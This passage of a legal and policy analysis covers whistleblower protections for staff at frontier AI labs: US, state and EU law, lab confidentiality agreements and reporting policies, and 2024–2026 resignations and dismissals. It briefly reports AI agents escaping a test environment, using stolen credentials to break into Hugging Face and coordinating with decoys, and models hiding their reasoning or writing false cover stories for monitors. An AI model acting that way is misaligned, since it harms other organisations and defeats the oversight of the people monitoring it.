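The state laws mainly restrict what an employer can do to an employee, but a lab might also sue her for disclosing a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) makes a person immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

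A lawyer is probably the most useful person for a worried employee to tell. The employee can show the lawyer all the evidence, and the lawyer can work out which law applies, who may receive the report and how much of the secret it needs to contain. Kodama and Chen advise staff to consult a lawyer before reporting, whether internally or outside the company.

The immunity has limits that an employee could easily miss. It protects her from liability for disclosing the secret, but the lab can still dismiss her. It does not excuse breaking into files without permission. Wilson and colleagues note that sharing trade secrets with the media, the public or a competitor remains illegal. The provision also does not cover disclosures to an external evaluator who is neither an official nor her lawyer.

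The purpose requirement again raises the problem of dangers that break no law. Suppose a covered employee in California tells the Attorney General that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and attaches part of the secret training method to explain why. She doesn't suspect the lab has broken any law. SB 53 forbids the lab to punish her or to enforce a contract that would have stopped her, but the federal immunity does not cover her disclosure, because she was not reporting a suspected violation.

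If the lab sued, the employee would have good arguments, but she would have to make them as a defendant. SB 53 would achieve little if a lab could sue the employees it could not fire, and most people would not call a confidential report to a state attorney general stealing a secret.

The employee would avoid most of the risk by leaving out the training method. Wilson and colleagues reason that a lab's safety process might be a trade secret while its results, such as a finding of substantial risk, might not be. The employee could report what the model did in the test, when the lab learned of it and what the lab decided, and let the Attorney General ask the lab for the rest.

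### The European route

European Union law offers another route, chiefly for staff whose employment contracts it governs. Since August 2026, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Directive covers employees, former employees and contractors who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. National laws put it into effect, so the details vary between countries.

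The EU Whistleblower Directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it, so employees can report some dangerous practices that are technically lawful. If a lab designed its tests so that they could never detect a risk the AI Act requires it to assess, an employee could report that even if the lab had completed every form.

An employee may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable models, has an online tool for whistleblowers.

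Unlike the American laws above, the Directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. It does so in any of these circumstances:

- The employee reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally beforehand, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
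- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would not deal with the breach effectively, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation, because of particular circumstances such as collusion between the authority and the company.

The Directive also makes it lawful to disclose a trade secret in a report or publication that meets its conditions, if the employee reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An employee would struggle to show that publishing model weights was necessary to reveal a breach.

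This resembles the defence Canada gives intelligence staff, in that going public is usually a last resort for when officials fail to act. It gives an authority a reason to answer on time and lets an employee know when she may stop waiting. The ICWPA has no equivalent, which is why the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard could go 241 days without security instructions.

The EU rules do little for the engineer in San Francisco. She can send a report to the AI Office, but her contract is presumably under California law, so the Directive would not protect her job. Section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not qualify. The trade secret immunity applies to disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to European ones.

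OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have made a separate promise that may reach further, by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, including its chapter on safety. Meta did not sign. Kodama and Chen quote the signatories' commitment not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it. The commitment covers risks even when no law has been broken, and its text does not limit it to staff in Europe. But the labs made it to the European Commission, and it gives a dismissed employee no obvious legal claim of her own.

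The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. This affects whistleblowers because nobody can breach those duties until they apply. The amendment did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier labs.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025 with support from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would protect reports of broken laws or of a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or another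 attacker steal model weights or algorithms, even if the weakness had caused no catastrophe and broken no rule.

The bill would protect employees' disclosures to government officials and people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold note that disclosures to the media or watchdog groups would probably have no protection. Any contract that waives an employee's rights under the bill would also be unenforceable.

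An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement, back pay and damages. If the department had not decided her case within 180 days, she could take it to federal court. That deadline matters because the department can be very slow. Wilson and colleagues report that an investigation prompted by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years, and that three more years passed before he gave a deposition.

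In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This version would cover contractors as well as employees. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower provisions, which they praised less warmly. All three proposals would require only a reasonable belief, protect internal and external reports, and stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. None had become law by late August 2026.

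### Would a federal danger standard go too far?

Supporters argue that the people who build a model are often the only ones who know enough to recognise its dangers, and that a ban on retaliation places almost no burden on an honest company because it does not delay releases or require new tests. Bullock and Arnold point to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, as evidence that insiders provide valuable information even in a heavily regulated industry. The comparison is imperfect because the Commission's programme pays for tips that lead to successful enforcement, while S. 1792 relies on protecting whistleblowers instead.

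Early evidence suggests that uncertainty keeps some AI staff quiet. Wilson and colleagues quote one employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would breach confidentiality agreements. A few quotations from an anonymous survey cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a single national rule, with a duty to tell staff about it, would help people who do not know that current law already protects them.

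The main objection is that a broad law would let a resentful employee hand over valuable secrets and call it a safety disclosure. Bullock and Arnold take this seriously but think limiting who can receive disclosures answers it. Wilson and colleagues add that there are few known cases of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI staff have had little protection to abuse. Limiting recipients is the better answer, although a government office that collected labs' secrets would attract spies and need security to match.

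Another difficulty is that AI researchers disagree deeply about what is dangerous. Some believe that every new frontier model endangers the public, so a lab could reasonably fear that they would be free to report any release. The requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific" excludes most such reports. An employee who says that advanced AI might one day escape human control is stating a general fear, while one who says that a particular model disabled its monitoring in a particular test is describing a specific danger. Many cases will fall between these, but judges could draw on decades of experience with the same standard for federal employees.

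The standard may be too narrow for some of the risks that worry AI staff most. Bullock and Arnold accept that reports of highly speculative future harms would probably not be protected, "for better or worse". Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. S. 1792 would help them once they had evidence about a particular system.

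Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals but think they miss some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. Wilson and colleagues note that government agencies have few qualified technical staff, so officials may be unable to judge the disclosures they receive. An employee may trust an external evaluator to understand her evidence, but none of the American laws or bills described here would protect her if she sent it to one.

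### The laws compared

| Law | What an employee may report | Who may receive it | Who it covers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate | Employees in any industry | Damages, reinstatement, $10,000 penalty, lawyers' fees |
| California SB 53 | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with authority to investigate | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Lawsuit, temporary court orders, lawyers' fees |
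| New York Labor Law 740 | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, and public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Reinstatement, lost pay, lawyers' fees, penalty, punitive damages |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Any member of the public may report, without specific protection | None of its own. Section 740 may apply |
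| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As SB 53, for dangers and for breaches of the Illinois Act | As SB 53, plus the state emergency management agency | As SB 53 | No lawsuit under the Act. The general Whistleblower Act may apply |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Trade secrets, to report a suspected violation of law | US officials, a lawyer, or a court under seal | Any individual | Immunity from trade secret liability, but no protection against dismissal |
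| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The employer, public authorities, and the public under set conditions | Workers, former workers and contractors under EU countries' laws | Varies by country |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers, and security weaknesses | Government officials and people inside the company | AI employees. The defence bill version adds contractors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

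## Confidentiality agreements and reporting policies at AI labs

The law overrides some terms in the contracts AI lab employees sign, so an employee can often tell someone outside the company about a danger even if her contract appears to forbid it. But an unenforceable term can still keep her quiet if she does not know it is unenforceable or cannot afford to challenge it in court.

### How the contracts restrict speech

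A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose the company's non-public information, usually for years after she leaves. Labs have a good reason to require one, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But an agreement can be too broad if it covers everything the company has not published, because that includes not only its training methods but also the fact that it skipped a safety test.

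A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when the criticism is true and relies only on public facts. Companies often ask for one when an employee leaves, and defend it as a way to end a dispute for good. The Future of Life Institute cites the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament, said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order Meta obtained to stop her disparaging the company. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

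Equity conditions make an employee's shares depend on her signing an agreement or staying silent. The company doesn't have to sue, because it can withhold the shares and leave the former employee to go to court. The researcher in the earlier example, dismissed after 18 months with $750,000 in shares still unvested, could also lose the $450,000 in vested shares she had already earned.

American law limits these terms mainly by protecting reports to particular recipients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies to impede staff from reporting possible securities violations to it. The federal immunity for giving trade secrets to an official or a lawyer applies whatever the contract says. An employer that does not mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees if it later sues the employee over a trade secret.

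Labour law instead protects speech about a particular subject, since most employees have a right to discuss their working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that right, ruled some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal because they were too broad. But the right does not cover supervisors, and a hazard to the public is not always a working condition. An employee who criticises a lab's safety record in a newspaper may therefore have no legal defence against a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause she signed.

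### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a researcher, hoping it would invest more in safety as its systems became more capable. He resigned after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He said OpenAI's exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, which he considered unethical. VentureBeat reported that he chose to give up his vested equity so he could criticise the company.

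In May 2024 Vox published leaked documents showing how OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI then said it would not enforce them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also backed away from a policy that threatened to take back stock options from people who did not cooperate, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.

Former employees who feared losing their shares had a strong reason to stay silent even if OpenAI never enforced the terms, and nobody can know how many criticisms they withheld. Whoever gave Vox the documents may well have broken a confidentiality agreement. The publicity seems to have prompted OpenAI to act when an individual's refusal to sign had not. The documents revealed how the company treated its staff and, judging by the published accounts, contained nothing a competitor could use to build a model.

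In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, nondisclosure and severance agreements. They said the agreements could have penalised staff who raised concerns with federal regulators, and required staff to waive their right to whistleblower compensation. *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, a PYMNTS summary of a Washington Post story, reports their claim that these terms broke federal law. If their description was accurate, these terms would have been the hardest for OpenAI to defend, because they restricted reports to the government as well as to the press.

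### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo was among them. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The only person to sign by name while employed at either lab was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

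1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risks with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise risks with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are appropriately protected.
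4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted limits on the fourth principle. They agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to raise concerns publicly.

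This order of steps is reasonable, but the letter set no deadline and named nobody to decide whether a process had "failed". A lab could say that its process worked because managers considered the concern and rejected it, while the employee could call the same rejection a failure. The EU's Whistleblower Directive avoids part of this dispute by giving authorities a deadline.

OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and safety leaders. It had introduced the hotline, called the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the letter appeared. The hotline met part of the second principle because staff could report to the company without giving their names, but it did not connect them to a regulator or an independent organisation.

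The first principle has had the most effect. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI later told the institute that it used such clauses only where it and an employee had agreed not to disparage each other.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published that October, told staff they could take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The version dated 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns" and handles them differently.

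OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, assigns an investigator, and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. Safety concerns go to the Compliance team, which consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Compliance may then raise the issue with senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it.

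There is a good argument for this difference. Researchers often disagree about safety, and they would probably speak less freely if every disagreement put a colleague under investigation. But the boundary is hard to apply. An intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, while failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework, is listed as a safety concern. An employee who discovers that her team skipped a required test may not know whether this was intentional. Whoever sorts her report therefore decides whether there will be an investigation. The Intelligence Community Inspector General has similar power when deciding whether a complaint is an urgent concern.

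OpenAI sets out no separate route for reports that accuse senior leaders. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator and may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. Investigators then take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. This process works for a complaint about an engineer, but it is unclear who the appropriate manager would be for one about the chief executive.

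OpenAI's security staff have two roles that could conflict. Global Security Investigations is one of the teams that can receive reports of misconduct, and Security is one of the teams that can lead an investigation. OpenAI lists media leaks and mishandling restricted data as misconduct, so a safety researcher who has copied test results as evidence might take her complaint to the people who would investigate her for copying them. The Integrity Line is safer for her because OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify an anonymous user, but she may still be identified if few people know about the problem.

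The policy is strongest on reports to outside authorities. OpenAI promises that staff may report to bodies including Congress, the SEC and the California Attorney General without telling the company first, and the promise expressly includes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. Because it covers all staff, on paper it helps an engineer whose job excludes her from SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

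The promise does not cover disclosures to reporters or external evaluators, except where EU law protects public disclosure. An employee in Dublin who goes to a newspaper may therefore have some protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

OpenAI bans retaliation, which it defines to include isolating someone or reducing her responsibilities but not "honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion is necessary, since filing a complaint can't exempt an employee from bad reviews. But a manager who wanted revenge would probably describe the retaliation as performance management, and the employee could challenge that only through the company's own investigators.

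### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic kept its policy private until after November 2025 and has since published an "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy". The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's set of public commitments on testing and safeguards. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that the published policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, and Anthropic handles other lawbreaking and misconduct under policies that AIWI described as not yet public.

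Anthropic staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI interprets the channel as open to research partners and evaluation organisations too, which would let an evaluator who noticed a broken commitment report it without going to the press. Anthropic also gives staff an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

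The narrow scope lets an employee compare what the lab did with a published promise. But if Anthropic never promised to avoid a dangerous practice, nobody can report the practice as a breach. SB 53 has the same disadvantage with safety frameworks.

### How the labs compare

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) collects survey answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI about their own policies. In the comparison below, the entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from that survey, and those for OpenAI and Anthropic also draw on the companies' published policies.

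| Lab | Who receives a report | Reports about senior leaders | Outside recipients | Promise on reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, human resources, Legal, Compliance, Security or an anonymous line | No separate route. May involve a board committee | Government agencies and Congress | Retaliation banned, with discipline for those responsible |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Investigators need no management approval | Protected if internal channels fail, according to its survey answer | Discipline for those responsible, and a procedure for investigating claims |
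| Google DeepMind | Board members, an ethics officer, Compliance, Legal, human resources or an outside third party | Investigators need no management approval | Protected if internal channels fail, according to its survey answer | Seven named forms of retaliation banned, with discipline and a procedure for investigating claims |
| xAI | Managers, human resources or Legal | Investigators need no management approval | Regulators only | No named forms of retaliation and no stated penalties |

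Google DeepMind reported the most complete set of commitments. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an outcome within 90, and lets staff go to regulators or other outside parties if it misses a deadline. xAI reported the least. Its policy covered violations of law but not breaches of its own safety framework, and staff could not use it to report a dangerous but legal practice. xAI told the institute that its policy was not public, although the EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, gives publishing the whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

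The institute asked whether each policy protected staff who went to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil society groups, after internal channels had failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose "full" protection, which amounts to accepting much of the letter's fourth principle. But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, and its published policy treats media leaks as misconduct. An employee would therefore be unwise to rely on a survey answer without seeing the same promise in the policy itself.

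Like the other three companies, OpenAI also told the institute that its investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. This may be true, but no lab described investigators who also report to an outside body, the way inspectors general report to Congress.

None of the four companies said that its policy specified remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, for an employee who proved retaliation. AIWI adds that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly, and that standard American employment terms preserve management's discretion to dismiss people. In most cases, then, an employee who suffered retaliation would have to rely on a statute that covered her.

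AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, but the figure alone cannot establish that. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if reporting internally were slightly safer than reporting externally. The figure does show that people who report internally can still face retaliation.

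AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. AIWI campaigns for labs to publish those policies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the secrecy of the policies makes the claim plausible. Staff cannot ask an outside lawyer to compare their lab's policy with a rival's if the rival keeps its policy private.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

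On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

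Coxon's posts would probably fail the content test because they described a race between companies and a danger from future systems, while a "substantial and specific danger" normally has to involve a particular system or practice. He also addressed the whole public, which no American whistleblower law lists as a recipient. It is unclear whether he had first raised his concerns inside Anthropic. The reported passages contain opinions and predictions but no technical information, so nothing in them makes the posts a leak.

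The posts were therefore neither a leak nor a protected disclosure, and the same is probably true of most public criticism by former lab staff. Whether former staff can speak depends largely on their contracts. Anthropic's decision to renounce non-disparagement clauses mattered more to Coxon than any whistleblower statute. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon had given up his equity. People who leave early usually lose unvested shares, so this alone does not show that Anthropic penalised him for speaking.

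On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (Stan, 2026) reported that he testified voluntarily and in person, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

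That claim is more specific than his posts, because an investigator could check it against the companies' review records. The council is also a better recipient than X. New York's Labor Law section 740 counts an elected local body as a "public body", so it could protect someone working in New York who gave the council similar information, though she would usually have to tell her employer first. The subpoenas matter because a lab would struggle to enforce a confidentiality agreement against testimony compelled by law, a defense that someone who volunteered the information would not have.

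Federal trade secret immunity covers disclosures to local officials only if they are made in confidence, so it would not protect a witness who described a secret training method at a public hearing. Published reports of Coxon's testimony do not suggest that he did this.

Turner told the council that he first tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon from inside the company, by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for the contract's wording and for oversight of the work. By his account, Google signed the deal before its senior policy staff had finished reviewing the proposal. He later left and published an essay about it. Google may have had good reasons to go ahead, and raising a concern internally doesn't give employees a veto. But Turner's colleagues could reasonably conclude that even a detailed proposal sent to the top of the company might not get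 an answer in time.

*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin encouraged current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* reports that the council also discussed an incentive programme for whistleblowers.

### The anonymous accounts of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

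OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

Parts of these accounts come much closer to describing a reportable danger than Coxon's posts did. A test in which a model deceives its monitors is specific evidence, and SB 53 lists evading a developer's control among the ways a model can cause a catastrophic risk. A covered employee who expected harm on the scale the law requires could take that evidence to the California Attorney General. The fear that executives will put profits first is an opinion about management and would not qualify without evidence of a particular decision.

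The recipient was a reporter, so the whistleblower laws of California and New York would not protect the sources who were employees. The article does not establish whether they had tried internal channels first. Some sources may not have worked for either company, and their employers' policies might not have restricted them.

It is harder to judge whether anyone leaked. The sources described the behaviour of unreleased models in general terms, and the published account contains no code, prompts or training methods. A lab could still argue that this behaviour is confidential, and under a broad agreement it might be right. Other parts of the story were already public, since Hubinger had written in September that AI development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and both companies had published results from unreleased models.

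A confidential report would have been of little use to some of these sources. According to Mills, the debate inside the companies included whether to train new models at all, which is a question about strategy. At OpenAI, Compliance can close a safety concern after finding that it raises "a business or policy decision" that the appropriate people have made or are making. Someone who disagrees with the decision can therefore use every internal channel correctly without changing anything.

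## Dismissals at OpenAI over alleged leaks

OpenAI dismissed researchers over alleged leaks in 2024 and again in autumn 2026. Both cases involved disputes over what safety staff had shared with outside researchers and whether OpenAI was really punishing them for something else.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on a team that OpenAI had set up to keep future AI systems under human control. In 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and did not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

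Aschenbrenner later gave his version in a podcast interview, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was failing to protect its model weights and algorithms from espionage, especially by China. After a serious security incident he sent the memo to the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for it. OpenAI then searched his communications and found a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said he had removed the confidential parts first. The company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. By his account, OpenAI also told him that "this is a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo.

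Mowshowitz points out that Aschenbrenner's account is only one side of the story. OpenAI had not responded to it more than a week later, but employers often decline to discuss dismissals, so its silence is weak evidence. But if the account is accurate, the company punished him more severely because he had reported a security weakness to its board, an obvious authorised recipient for such a warning.

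The law would also treat his two documents differently. The memo stayed inside the company and described a weakness that a foreign state could exploit, so the proposed federal bill, S. 1792, would probably protect it. The brainstorming document went to private individuals, and no American whistleblower law lists them as recipients. An employer that wanted to punish him for the memo could therefore cite the brainstorming document instead, much as Zaid saw hostile managers use real security lapses in clearance cases.

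Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI dismissed another safety official, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026. She had opposed allowing sexual content in ChatGPT. The company alleged that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

### From the Hugging Face intrusion to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and obtain information for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They had also set up a message board to coordinate and had planned to use some agents as decoys, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026).

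OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident independently, and gave METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, six days of access. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. METR's report clarified the scale of the attack, but METR called the investigation "brief".

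The dispute grew during September:

- **1 September:** The Information published an article about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model would be harder to monitor. Monitoring here means reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour.
- **9 September:** Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI cited reporting and research suggesting that the company might have limited the audit, and that the agents' operation was broader than it had acknowledged.
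- **12 September:** Sam Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access".
- **22 September:** OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including time for a company to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.
- **29 September:** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which AI companies agreed to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its four commitments "morally binding".

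On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal later identified them as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. In September, all three had posted on X, either calling for AI companies to slow down or raising safety concerns. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

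The timing looks suspicious, but the three were not alone in speaking out. In July, more than a thousand staff at top AI companies had signed an open letter calling for a slowdown.

The researchers answered on 8 October with a four-page open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust". An unnamed research leader had already agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied any retaliation in a 7 October memo to staff, so the company had probably received the letter before it became public.

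### What each side says

OpenAI first alleged that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told reporters it had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had violated, OpenAI did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (2026) give the fullest accounts from both sides.

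| | OpenAI's position | The researchers' accounts | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The same allegation against all three: repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job" | What he told METR, when, and which rule it broke |
| Balesni | As above | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He says he never shared company intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | What he shared, and with whom |
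| Wang | As above | OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes" | Whether OpenAI accepts this account, and whether it alleges anything more |
| Reason for the dismissals | A breach of trust, not safety concerns or speaking out | Balesni calls the dismissals "pretextual". Wang says the reasons are "not adding up" | The investigation's findings and who made the decision |

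The researchers also deny giving The Information its story about Astra. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of doing so.

Several of these statements could be true together. OpenAI might have given Korbak one reason in the meeting and relied on others as well. Wang might have had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and still have broken a rule by opening it later. OpenAI has described all three people in the same words, but they may not have done the same kind of thing, since Wang's account involves no outside recipient.

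### Applying the four tests

Very little is public about what the researchers shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Labs have a strong reason to keep such details secret, but an auditor might need them to work out how agents had escaped from a test environment.

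In their published statements, Korbak and Balesni describe their contact with outsiders as part of their work, not as a report of wrongdoing. The content test therefore fits them poorly, even if their accounts are true. They could have a fair complaint about their dismissals without being whistleblowers in the legal sense.

The result of the recipient test depends on which organisation received the information, and OpenAI has not named it. If it was METR, as Korbak's account suggests, OpenAI had authorised METR to receive some of its secrets, but that did not make METR a recipient of protected complaints. Anything Korbak told METR within the limits of the audit was probably neither a leak nor a protected disclosure, much like the analyst's conversation with a cleared colleague. He therefore had no whistleblower law to rely on once OpenAI decided that he had gone beyond those limits.

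OpenAI mainly alleges that the researchers shared information through improper channels. The company says it had clear policies, while the researchers wrote that the incident was "without precedent" and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Both may be right, because a lab can have a clear general rule against sharing research information but no settled rule about what an auditor's contact at the lab may disclose after AI agents break into another company.

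A reviewer could check Balesni's claim that he removed sensitive material by comparing the originals with what he sent. But he and OpenAI might disagree about which details were sensitive, especially any about infrastructure. No outside reviewer is known to have made this comparison or examined any other part of the case.

The tests barely apply to Wang's case as she describes it, because they are for judging disclosures and she says she disclosed nothing. Her case depends on whether she used access the company had left open by mistake, and how quickly she said so. OpenAI's email and IT records could probably settle both questions.

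### When an employee's job is to brief an evaluator

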